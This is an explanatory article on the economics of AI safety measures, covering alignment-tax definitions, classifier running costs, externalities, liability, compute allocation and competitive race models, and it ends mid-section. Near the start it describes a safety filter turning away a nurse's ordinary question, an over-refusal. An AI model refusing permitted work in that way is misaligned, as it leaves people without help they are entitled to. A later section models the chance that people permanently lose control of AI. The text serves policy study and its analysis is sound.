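# The costs of AI safety measures and why they discourage adoption

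## What a safety measure can cost

An AI safety measure is anything a developer does to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, train them to decline certain requests, filter their answers, protect their files from theft and sometimes hold back a release. Each of these measures requires the developer to give something up. Researchers study how large these sacrifices are, who bears them, and whether they lead companies to leave out precautions that other people would have wanted. Economists, AI researchers and AI companies have all written on the subject, but they often mean different things by "cost".

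A safety cost, in the broad sense, is everything a developer gives up by adopting a safety measure: money, time or product performance. One precaution can involve all three. Suppose a company pays biologists to try to get its new chatbot to give instructions for making a pathogen. If the company delays the launch for three weeks until they finish, it also loses three weeks of subscriptions, which is a delay cost. If it then installs a filter that blocks dangerous answers but also turns away a nurse with an ordinary question about infection, the chatbot becomes less useful to her. That loss of capability or usefulness is a performance cost. Engineers call the nurse's case an over-refusal, meaning that a model or filter declines a harmless request.

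Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs filters of this kind, called classifiers, to catch answers about bioweapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that these classifiers account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models and cut into its margins.

### The alignment tax

Researchers usually call these costs an "alignment tax" or "safety tax". The tax is the extra cost of an aligned system, one that behaves as intended, compared with a system built without that aim. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum for AI safety research, notes that the tax includes developer time, extra computing power and lost performance as well as money, although the word "tax" misleads people into thinking only of money.

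With no alignment tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all of its performance, so a developer can either deploy an unaligned system or get no benefit from AI at all. According to LessWrong, the truth probably lies between these extremes. But a tax well below the maximum can still be prohibitive. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) discusses a proposal to build only AI systems at the level of 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe and would still have some use, but the proposal fails because many developers would refuse to give up everything that later systems can do.

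Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who previously ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, distinguished two responses to the tax. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* traces the distinction to his April 2020 talk *Current work in AI alignment*. One response is to get developers to pay the tax, either by persuading them individually or, according to the EA Forum, by helping groups coordinate to pay it together. The other is to reduce the tax. Researchers can do that by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are already suited to alignment, or by finding a low-tax aligned version of an algorithm that developers want to use anyway. Reducing the tax also makes developers easier to persuade.

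*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is an example of the second response. The method adds synthetic data about AI behaviour to the material on which a model first trains. The paper defines the tax as lost general capability plus the complexity of implementing a technique, and it presents the method as low on both. Developers can insert the data into an existing training mix without new algorithms. Complexity is easy to overlook, but a technique that leaves a model's abilities intact may still go unused if it requires developers to rebuild the training process.

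Many technical papers use the term far more narrowly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a subtraction,

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\text{model before safety training}) - \Phi(\text{model after safety training}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests. This has the advantage that anyone with the two models can compute it. It leaves out staff time, money and delay, so a technique could score zero here and still occupy a large team for half a year. It also leaves open how much safer the model became. A developer could report a tiny tax simply because the training barely changed anything.

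*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) deals with this last problem by fixing the safety target first. It defines the "alignment burden" as the amount of some resource that a given method needs to bring a given model from a stated starting point down to a tolerated rate of violations. The burden can be measured as the number of failures that testers find and developers must correct, as training data or computing power, or as lost capability. Only lost capability is the tax in the narrow technical sense, and a method may lose little capability while needing a great deal of effort.

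### Performance, development and time

Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, gave a fuller breakdown in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from around the start of 2023. A performance tax is a loss of performance compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing power and payment for people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to get from a pretrained model (one that has learned to predict text and little else) to a version aligned well enough to release.

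Leike also suggested converting lost performance into money by measuring how much extra computing power the aligned model needs, when answering, to match the baseline on tasks where it does worse. If it must write two answers and keep the better one, each task takes twice the computing power, a tax of 100%. If it needs four attempts, but only on a tenth of tasks, the three extra attempts on those tasks raise total computing power by 30%. (Leike's post gives 40%, which counts the first attempt as extra.) The conversion works for a model that has become a little less reliable, but it works badly for the nurse and the filter, because more computing power does not recover an answer that the company has decided to block.

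How much such a percentage matters depends on what it is measured against. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a commercial product, but a much higher tax might be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, which have no customers to lose. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise it to 11%, which a developer might well accept. This assumes that the new model does not carry a much higher performance tax than the last one. Otherwise, the losses compound with each generation.

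His figures for the other two taxes are rough and describe old systems. He guessed that the total cost of developing InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, was about 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. The alignment process for GPT-3 took about nine months. By the time of the post, OpenAI could get a fairly good model through the process in three months because it could reuse code and data.

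Daniel Kokotajlo had already drawn similar distinctions in terms of competitiveness in *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020). He calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or operate, and date-competitive if its makers can have it ready as soon as its rivals or not much later. Leike's taxes mostly correspond to these three kinds.

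| What the developer gives up | Leike's tax | Kokotajlo's competitiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability or usefulness | Performance | Performance |
| Extra computing power for each answer | Performance, once converted into computing power | Cost |
| Staff, data and computing power to develop the measure | Development | Cost |
| Time before release | Time to deployment | Date |

The mismatch in the second row matters when comparing sources, because a writer following Leike may report a safeguard's running cost as lost performance, while one following Kokotajlo will list it under cost.

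The two schemes also use different baselines. Leike compares a model with an unaligned version of itself, and Kokotajlo compares it with whatever rivals have built. A developer with a comfortable lead can therefore incur a performance tax and remain performance-competitive, while one that is only level with its rivals would fall behind. The kind of competitiveness that matters also depends on the scenario. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first project to reach a certain level of capability gains a decisive advantage, so a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it arrives 100 days late. In another, the economy changes over decades, and a delay hardly matters but small differences in price and quality do. A safety measure whose main drawback is delay would be ruinous in the first scenario and acceptable in the second.

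### When the cost falls, and on whom

Some safety costs arise once, such as writing the software for safety training, while others recur with every use. Running a classifier on each answer creates an inference overhead, the extra computing power a safeguard uses each time the model responds. If a measure costs $F$ to develop and $c$ per answer, then $n$ answers cost $F + cn$ in total, or $F/n + c$ each. With heavy use, $F/n$ becomes negligible but $c$ stays the same. This favours large developers when $F$ is the main expense, and Leike adds that development costs depend little on the size of the model. The classifiers that Amodei describes mostly add to $c$, so their total cost grows with the number of answers. Development costs can also recur, since Leike expected current alignment techniques to stop working on sufficiently capable models, and each replacement would bring a new $F$ and possibly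 a new delay.

A safety measure also uses staff, computing power and time that could have gone to other work. The value of the best alternative use of these resources is the measure's opportunity cost. For example, a company that assigns chips it already owns to safety research pays nothing extra for the chips, but it can't use them for anything else in the meantime. For a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models among the most capable in existence, the opportunity cost can exceed the money spent. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and its statement that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Under those conditions, any computing power given to safety research is taken from another use.

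Gan models this displacement with a developer that puts 50% of its computing power into capability research (making stronger models), 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Suppose the developer wants to double the safety share to 10%. If it takes the 5 points from customers, they lose a ninth of the computing power that serves them, and new models arrive on their original dates. If it takes them from capability research, customers keep their share for now, but research slows. The model assumes that the pace of research varies with the square root of its computing power, so a cut from 50 to 45 points slows it by about 5%. Customers then wait longer for better models and for any computing power that research would have released on finishing. The starting shares are also assumptions, and real companies may divide their computing power differently. Gan notes that, according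 to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, compared with 55% of computing power in the scenario. Whatever the exact numbers, an opportunity cost can turn into a delay cost, depending on where the developer finds the resources. This is also a reason to add up costs carefully, because counting both the rent on a set of chips and the full sales they might have brought in would count the same chips twice.

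A developer can lose more from a safety measure than society does, or less. If a postponed launch sends subscribers to a rival, the developer loses their fees, but the subscribers still have a chatbot and the rival has the money, so society as a whole may lose very little. The nurse, by contrast, goes without an answer, while the company loses no revenue if she keeps her subscription. It therefore matters whose losses an estimate includes. Amodei's 5% is a cost to Anthropic, whereas Gan counts the services that customers forgo. Economists call a harm or benefit an externality when it falls on people outside the decision and the decider's own costs do not reflect it. Much of the harm that safety measures prevent is an externality, which is why Amodei treats the choice to run or drop a classifier as an externality problem.

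### The part that does not pay for itself

Much safety work needs no outside encouragement because customers want it. A reader of Allan Dafoe's essay *AI Governance* (2020) made this objection to the claim that competition reduces safety, noting that people pay extra for safe cars and baby products and that manufacturers advertise their safety. Dafoe, who according to GovAI founded that organisation and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, replied that he meant the safety of the developer and perhaps the world, not the customer's. He agreed that competition will produce safety where it helps a company win. Since safety and performance are hard to separate, he proposed using the word "safety" only for safety work that doesn't contribute to performance. Companies have a commercial reason to neglect this remaining work, which is the kind in dispute.

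The pretrained model behind a chatbot is awkward to use because it hasn't yet been trained to help. Training it on people's ratings of its answers makes it better behaved and much easier to sell. Leike reported that most OpenAI customers preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size, and that human raters on average preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The safety cost of that training is negative, because the developer is better off for doing it. But Leike noted that the comparison left out content restrictions and other safeguards, which may impose a cost when they block legitimate uses. So a package of safety measures can pay for itself overall even if the developer would save money by removing some of them.

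Whether a cost can be negative depends partly on how it is defined. The subtraction above gives a negative cost whenever the safer model scores higher. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the safety tax as a sacrifice of general performance that safety training "will inevitably" bring. This definition rules out a negative cost, though that question should be settled by experiment. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that one must fall as the other rises. That seems the better policy, since results differ with the training method and the test.

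*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) goes further and argues that researchers should look for techniques that make models both safer and more capable, since even a developer with no interest in safety would have to adopt them to keep up. One commenter replied that only methods that do not pay for themselves should be counted, much as Dafoe does, and added that a gain in capability does not make a method free if the same money would have bought a larger gain elsewhere. The post's writers answered that some safety techniques might be the cheapest way to get certain capabilities. That would meet the objection, but it has to be shown for each technique.

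The other objection is that the average effect of safety work on usefulness is different from the gap in difficulty between building the nearest safe version of a very powerful AI and building the nearest dangerous one. Safety work can improve products on average while that gap stays wide. The post's writers accepted the distinction.

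## Why one company may spend too little on safety

Even a company with no rivals can turn down a safety measure that would be worth its cost to society. Suppose the company cares only about profit. It adopts a measure if the fall in its own expected losses, plus any extra profit from sales, exceeds the safety cost:

$$(p_0 - p_1)L + G > C$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the yearly chances of an accident without and with the measure, $L$ is the part of the harm that the company would bear, $G$ is the extra profit from customers who want the measure, and $C$ is the measure's yearly cost. Replacing $L$ with the whole harm tests whether the measure is worthwhile for everyone.

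In an invented example, a safety measure costs $40 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. The accident would do $10 billion of harm, of which the company would bear $2 billion, and the measure attracts no new customers. Society gains $100 million a year from the lower risk, but the company gains only $20 million, so it declines. If its engineers cut the cost to $15 million a year, it would adopt the measure without outside pressure. At any cost between $20 million and $100 million, the company would decline a measure that is worth its cost to society. To adopt the measure at $40 million, the company would have to bear more than 40% of the harm or earn more than $20 million a year from customers who value the measure.

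Christiano's two responses to the alignment tax both apply here. Researchers can reduce the cost of safety measures to less than $20 million, or governments and customers can change what the company could lose or gain.

### Why the company gains less than society

The $8 billion that falls on other people is an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a system that produces intimate images of people without their consent, causing the victims psychological and social harm that the developer does not suffer. According to the report, companies have even less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. People are unlikely to sue over a few dollars, and they don't know whom to sue if they can't tell which system caused the loss.

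*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls the company's share of the social cost its "skin in the game". The share is 20% in the example, and a planner acting for society would set it at 100%. The paper also describes how a company that checks whether its AI system works properly pays for all of the work but produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that others can use. So even a company that bore all the harm from its own accidents would probably do too little of this work, because it would ignore the accidents that its methods prevent elsewhere.

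Limited liability is another reason why the company's share may be small. Lawyers and economists call an injurer "judgment-proof" if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully, a problem that the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed. Suppose a court would hold the company responsible for all $10 billion, but the company owns only $2 billion. It can't lose more than that, so it has some reason to make the accident less likely but no reason to make it less severe. If a measure reduced the harm from $10 billion to $5 billion, the company would still lose everything. It also wouldn't choose to insure itself against the remaining $8 billion, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out, because it would be paying premiums to cover damages it would never have to pay.

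A judgment-proof company, one that can't pay for all the harm it might cause, also has a reason to spend more on precautions. It might otherwise lose that money in court, so precautions cost it less than they seem to. Shavell noted that such a company could in theory take too much care. But the effect is tiny when accidents are rare. If the company spends $15 million and still has a 1% chance of losing everything, the expected saving is $150,000. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also cites strong evidence from environmental liability that judgment-proof companies take less care. A large AI developer could pay for many accidents in full, though, so limited liability matters most for small companies and for disasters whose damages exceed even a large company's assets.

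Customers could make up the difference by paying more for a safer product, but only if they can tell which product is safer. George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*, explains what can happen when they can't. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offer a price that reflects the average quality. Owners of good cars find this price too low and withdraw them from sale, which lowers the average quality and then the price again. A customer who compares two chatbots has a similar problem, because an hour of use reveals little about how carefully each developer tested for rare failures. The careful developer can't charge more for its extra testing, so $G$ stays near zero. Independent testing could help, although evidence from companies is needed to show whether buyers pay for safety they can observe.

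Concern for reputation partly makes up for a company's weak incentive to spend on safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that releasing risky models could damage users' trust, which may give companies a stronger long-term reason to invest in safety than short-term pressures suggest. This works best for failures common enough for users to notice, and gives much less protection against kinds of accidents that have never happened.

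The 2025 report also argues that companies underinvest because they pay for precautions now, while the benefits are uncertain and come later. Suppose the $15 million measure must be paid for now but lowers the risk only in one year, five years from now. If the company discounts future money at 10% a year, its $20 million gain is worth about $12 million today, so it doesn't buy the measure. Society's gain, discounted at the same rate, is worth about $62 million, so the measure is still worth buying. A 50% chance that the measure will fail would also halve both gains. Delay and uncertainty each shrink the two gains by the same proportion, but either can push the company's smaller gain below the price. The gap between the company and society widens if investors or executives discount the future more heavily than society does.

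For AI, these arguments are mostly theoretical. The 2025 report acknowledges that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and it relies on economic principles and studies from other fields.

### When one company builds the model and others use it

A travel agency may run its booking assistant on a language model rented from a developer. If the assistant gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a trip, the agency loses the customer's goodwill, while the developer may lose nothing directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses how much each side spends on safety in this situation.

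The model has one provider and several competing firms that use its AI. The provider first decides how much data to collect for safety training. Each firm then bargains with the provider over its fee, decides how much safety data to add for its own version, and finally decides how much to sell. Everyone maximises profit and anticipates the later steps. A firm's cost per unit sold is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

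where $n$ is the provider's safety data and $k$ is the firm's own. The term $a$ is the cost with a perfectly trained model, $b$ measures the extra cost of accidents that more training could prevent, and $\beta$ determines how quickly that cost falls. The exponent $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data helps a travel agency less than data from the agency itself. If $\rho$ is one half, 1,600 examples from the provider do as much for the agency as 40 of its own.

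Each firm aims for a certain total, which is higher when accidents cost it more and lower when data is expensive. It adds only what it needs to reach that total:

$$k = \max(0,\ k_m - n^{\rho})$$

If the target $k_m$ is 100 and the provider's data is worth 40, the firm adds 60. If the provider raises its contribution to 80, the firm adds 20, and the product is exactly as safe as before. Extra data from the provider makes the product safer only once the provider's total contribution exceeds 100, when the firm adds nothing.

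Firms will pay a higher fee for a safer model, which gives the provider a reason to contribute. But the two sides bargain over the fee, so the provider gets only part of what the firms gain. In an invented case that follows Tsoy's formulas, ten firms pay $16 for each example they collect, the provider pays $1, and a flat subscription fee gives the provider half of the joint gain. Total cost is lowest when the provider collects 6,400 examples, which are worth as much to each firm as 80 of its own, and each firm adds 20. But the provider stops at 1,600, because collecting the other 4,800 would cost it $4,800 and bring it only $3,200, half of the $6,400 the firms would save.

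In this case bargaining wastes money without making the product less safe, because the firms make up the shortfall. But if the provider's data alone exceeds the firms' target, any cut in the provider's spending lowers the total. Tsoy finds that the provider spends less when it charges by the amount of text processed than when it charges a subscription, because a charge on each use discourages the firms from using the model. The firms would collectively be willing to pay the provider to do more, but negotiating fees separately does not produce this payment.

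The firms tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A firm that reduces its accident costs can charge less and take customers from the others, and it ignores their losses. In the formulas, each firm's target is twice the level that is best for the industry when there are ten firms, moderately similar products ($\gamma = 0.5$ in Tsoy's notation) and $\beta = 1$. The chance to take customers also gives firms a reason to pay more for a safer model, so the provider may underspend or overspend depending on which effect is larger.

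"Overspending" here is judged by the industry's profit, which leaves out harm to people outside the industry. Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds the benefits consumers get from the products but still omits the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. When an extension of the model includes this harm, the best level of safety spending can rise because training prevents accidents, or fall because safer products are cheaper to supply, so firms sell more of them and cause more of the accidents that training can't prevent.

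Another extension of Tsoy's model makes the provider liable. If lawmakers move part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, safety spending doesn't change, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost. Adding new liability increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents it covers. Otherwise, the added costs reduce profits and sales, and safety spending falls with them.

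Tsoy does not test the model against data and excludes catastrophic risks. The model also assumes that all firms are alike and that extra safety training never makes a product less useful. The last assumption removes one of the main drawbacks that developers worry about, so the model probably makes safety look easier to sell than it is.

### How the necessary spending may change

A safety measure may require little investment for today's models but a lot for more capable ones, or the reverse. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) represents this as a curve that shows, for each level of capability, how much developers must have invested in safety relative to their investment in capability.

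Some problems have a lasting solution. Builders can keep using the same fire-resistant materials in much larger buildings. Computer security, by contrast, takes continual work because new systems bring new vulnerabilities. Cotton-Barratt thinks most cases combine the two, with a large problem that researchers solve once and a smaller ongoing cost.

Suppose developers have invested $1 billion in a technology's capabilities and need $10 million of safety work, a tax of 1%. By the time they have invested $10 billion, they need $5 billion of safety work, or 50%. At $100 billion, they need $6 billion, or 6%. A developer that always spent 10% of its capabilities investment on safety would have more than enough safety work at $1 billion and $100 billion, but only a fifth of what it needed at $10 billion.

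Cotton-Barratt expects such a peak to be typical. A weak technology needs little safety work, and a mature one needs only routine use of known methods. In between, developers also have to pay for the research that finds those methods. For AI, he expects the peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. He guesses that the height of the peak matters most for whether developers will pay, followed by how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and where the tax settles afterwards. A peak of 0.1% of capability spending would be fairly easy to meet, while one of 1,000 times capability spending would require very serious coordination.

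A rising cost can lead a company to drop a safety measure even if its incentives stay the same. The company in the earlier example adopted the measure when it cost $15 million. Suppose its models become more capable, so that the measure now costs $40 million and an accident would do $20 billion of harm. Society's gain from the measure doubles to $200 million a year. But if the company owns only $2 billion, it can't lose more than that in an accident, so its own gain is still $20 million and it drops the measure.

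The curves in *Safety tax functions* are illustrations, not based on measurements. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that neither capability nor safety is a single quantity, and that some safety work may be possible only after a system reaches a certain level of capability. The curve also differs depending on how much risk people will accept. These curves lie close together for a well-understood problem but may be far apart for AI, so a developer may not know whether its safety budget is ample or far too small.

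Developers can more easily afford a costly safety measure if they don't have to apply it to everything. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* calculates that a measure that makes an action 100 times as expensive adds only about 10% to total costs if the developer applies it to one action in a thousand. The developer could reserve its most expensive and reliable systems for critical work, such as building new frontier models. It could also arrange its processes so that few actions are critical, much as companies give only a few employees access to the bank account.

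Applying the safety measure only to the riskiest uses of the company's system could change its decision. Suppose that a tenth of the uses account for 90% of the risk that the $40 million measure removes, and that the measure's cost is proportional to use. Restricting the measure to those uses lowers its cost to $4 million and the company's gain to $18 million, so the company adopts it. This approach depends on knowing in advance which uses are dangerous and, according to the essay, would fail if the risk were spread widely across tasks.

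### Taking computing power from customers or from research

Gan asks whether a frontier developer should take extra computing power for safety from customers or from capability research. In Gan's model, the decision is made by a regulator who wants to minimize the chance of catastrophe rather than a company seeking profit, so the answer shows what someone who took all the harm into account would choose.

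The model covers a "takeoff period", which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines as the time from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. Gan takes the main risk judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce this chance to 40%. In the main comparison, the regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period, about two months' worth, and lets no level of capability arrive more than 12 months late.

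Taking computing power from capability research slows that research, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. But the developer also spends longer at each level, which gives the AI more opportunities to cause a disaster. In Gan's baseline, the extra time for safety research matters more, so a unit of computing power taken from capability research reduces the total hazard by 25% more than a unit taken from customers.

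Taking computing power from research also harms customers, because each percentage point taken delays the end of the period by about three days. How much they lose depends on whether the research chips can serve customers afterwards. If the chips can do so immediately, the customers' share jumps to 95%, so they lose a lot from any delay and it is better to take the computing power from them now. If the chips are unsuitable, the customers' share stays at 45%, they lose little from a delay, and research should contribute as well. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5% after the period ends.

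The table gives the chance of catastrophe under the best rules Gan found. "Constant" rules keep the same shares throughout, and "varying" rules change them as capability rises.

| Source and timing of extra safety computing power | Research chips can serve customers afterwards | They cannot |
|---|---|---|
| No extra safety computing power | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Customers only, constant | 57.7% | 57.7% |
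| Customers or research, constant | 57.7% | 54.8% |
| Customers only, varying | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Customers or research, varying | 51.0% | 50.1% |

At this budget, the timing of safety work matters more than the source of its computing power. The best varying rule that draws only on customers puts more than a third of computing power into safety at the start and returns to the original 5% halfway through the rise in capability. Early safety work takes little from customers because the developer then has fewer chips and weaker models, and the knowledge gained reduces nearly all the later danger. The source matters much more if the regulator allows a far larger sacrifice, 69.1% of services. Varying rules that draw only on customers then leave a 30% chance of catastrophe. If research also contributes, the chance falls to 21% when its chips can later serve customers and 14.5% when they can't.

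Several assumptions can reverse the conclusion about whether safety work should take computing power from capability research or from customers. If capability research uses more than 64% of computing power, each percentage point taken from it causes less delay, and research should contribute even when its chips can later serve customers. Gan applies this to the developer that spent at least 73% of its computing budget on uses other than paying customers, and concludes that it should slow capability research to do more safety work. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%. The result also depends on how quickly additional service loses value to customers, which Gan assumes rather than estimates. The break-even point is the same if the initial chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, and varying rules that take computing power only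 from customers then reduce that chance to 14%.

These percentages follow from risk judgments and assumed formulas, so they are not forecasts. Gan measures customers' losses as an index of services, which doesn't show how much revenue the developer would lose, and assumes that the regulator can observe and enforce each use of computing power. A company deciding for itself would weigh the alternatives differently. Gan infers from the registration statement of Anthropic, the developer in question, that the company values additional computing power for research more than the revenue from serving customers, partly because research keeps it ahead of its rivals.

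## How competition changes the decision

A company that spends time on safety can lose its market to a rival that doesn't. Suppose two companies race to release a product, and the winner gets a prize worth 100 unless a disaster leaves both with nothing. The risk of a disaster is 5% if both companies are careful, 15% if only one is, and 25% if neither is. If they take equal care, each has a 50% chance of winning the race. If only one is careful, the careless one works faster and has a 75% chance of winning.

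If both companies are careful, each can expect 0.95 × 50 = 47.5, which is the 95% chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by half the prize. If only one is careful, the careless company can expect 0.85 × 75 = 63.75 and the careful one 0.85 × 25 = 21.25. If neither is careful, each can expect 0.75 × 50 = 37.5.

| The company's choice | Its rival is careful | Its rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 47.5 | 21.25 |
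| Careless | 63.75 | 37.5 |

Carelessness gives a company a higher expected payoff whether or not its rival is careful, so economists call it a dominant strategy. Both companies therefore cut corners and expect 37.5 each, although they would expect 47.5 each if both were careful. Neither can reach 47.5 alone, because a company that becomes careful while its rival doesn't sees its expected payoff fall to 21.25.

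If carelessness saves less time, the careless company might win only 55 times out of 100. Cutting corners against a careful rival then brings 0.85 × 55 = 46.75, less than the 47.5 from taking care. Staying careful against a careless rival brings 0.85 × 45 = 38.25, more than the 37.5 from also cutting corners. Each company now does better by taking care, whatever its rival does, although the prize and the risks are the same as before. Cutting corners becomes the better choice once the careless company wins more than about 56 times out of 100. Rivals may therefore both adopt a safety measure that slows them slightly and both reject one that slows them a lot. These figures don't include the externality described earlier, the harm to outsiders.

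### Races in which each company chooses once

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this kind, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In it, developers race to build a powerful AI, and each decides once how much safety to give up for speed. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, the model shows that each developer can rationally cut its own safety spending to win, even when this leads to a high risk of a calamity in which nobody wins. How much they cut depends on how much a small lead raises their chance of winning. If speed had no effect on who won, nobody would give up safety for it. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that, under most assumptions, a race is at least as dangerous when a small lead raises that chance by more.

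Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each company decide how much computing power to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. A company's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, so a company with 60 units against a rival's 40 wins 60% of the time. In their main version any company can cause a disaster, and then nobody gets the prize and every company pays a further cost. Performance $p$ and safety $s$ depend on the computing power that a company gives to each:

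$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

The variable $s$ is the odds that the company avoids causing a disaster, so $s = 9$ means nine to one, or a 90% chance. The constants $A$ and $B$ measure how productive its work is, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly its results improve with more computing power. The exponent $\theta$ represents the safety tax. When it is above zero, better performance makes a system harder to keep safe.

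Suppose computing power becomes so cheap that a company uses four times as much for both safety and performance. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both one half, performance doubles. The extra safety work would double the odds of avoiding a disaster, but the better performance divides them by $2^{\theta}$. With $\theta$ at 0.5, odds of 9 to 1 improve to about 12.7 to 1, and the company's risk falls from 10% to 7%. With $\theta$ at 1.5, the odds worsen to about 6.4 to 1, and the risk rises to almost 14%. Real companies would also change how they divide the computing power. Jensen and colleagues allow for this and still find that, between identical companies, cheaper computing power makes the race more dangerous if $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$ and safer if it is smaller.

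More competitors can also shift spending from safety to speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides its limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry spends more of them on speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

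When the number of companies racing to build AGI passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda's explanation, reported by UChicago Harris (2026), is that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part. In an invented example, ten equal companies compete for a prize of 100, with a 30% chance of a catastrophe in which each would lose 100. Each expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23. If one company quits, it gives up its chance at the prize, and if that lowers the risk of catastrophe to 28%, it expects −28. So it stays in the race, although all ten would do better if nobody raced.

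### Releasing first or waiting for a rival

A company that releases a capability before its rivals may gain extra profit or a stronger position, known as a first-mover advantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons to expect one in AI. Users supply data that helps the company improve its model, which attracts more users. A better internal model helps staff write the code for the next one. Customers who have built a system into their work, or whose assistant has learned their habits, find it hard to switch. The advantage may be small, though. The paper cites Hagiu and Wright, who argue that user data matters less when rivals can get similar data or when additional data soon stops improving the model.

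Choi and colleagues' model has two companies and two periods. A company that releases in the first period finds out whether its product is safe and can withdraw it if not. A company that waits can test its product first, though its tests may miss a danger. If the early product is safe, its maker keeps more than half of the market when the rival arrives.

Suppose a safe product earns a sole seller 100 in each period, while an unsafe one costs it 500. There is a 20% chance that both companies' products share a dangerous flaw, which tests would certainly find. Releasing in the first period then loses 20 on average (80 in expected profit minus 100 in expected damage) and reveals nothing that testing would not. If both companies wait, they share the market in the second period if the products are safe, and each expects to earn 40.

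But suppose a company that releases early while its rival waits would keep 80% of the market. It loses 20 in the first period and expects 0.8 × 80 = 64 in the second, for a total of 44, while the rival expects 16. If both release early, they share the first-period loss and expect 30 each. Releasing early is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both companies release early and earn less than if both had waited.

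In this example, both companies release early if the first to release keeps more than 75% of the market, and both wait if it keeps less than 62.5%. Between these figures, each company does what it expects the other to do. Two companies that would both prefer to wait can therefore release early because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues describe this as a race driven by fear of missing out.

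Companies may instead wait too long to release. When tests are poor, releasing a product may be the only way to learn whether it is safe, but each company would rather learn from its rival's release. In the example, if a company that releases early keeps only 55% of the market, a company whose rival has released expects 36 by waiting and 30 by releasing too. Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of an unsafe product rises, companies first rush, then wait too long, and finally, when the risk is high enough that neither should release early, neither does.

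In the model, a race to the bottom is more likely when the two companies' products are similar, so that their risks are more closely linked. Releasing first wins customers only from a rival whose product is also safe, because if the rival's product turns out to be unsafe, the company gets those customers anyway. When risks are linked, a company with a safe product is more likely to have a rival with a safe product, so it gains more by releasing first. Better testing makes waiting more useful, but it also means a company learns less from its rival's release, so it has less reason to let the rival go first.

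Liability can't fully correct these incentives. In the model, a sole seller chooses the best release date for society if it bears a share $1/(1+C)$ of the harm, where $C$ is the benefit to customers for each unit of the seller's profit. If customers gain as much as the company does, that share is one half. It is below 100% because the company ignores its customers' gains as well as other people's losses. Even at that share, competition can make companies release too early.

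### When rivals can watch each other

The companies in the first game choose only once, but AI developers can change speed when a rival does, so they can reward restraint. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government telling them to, as Amodei urged in September 2026.

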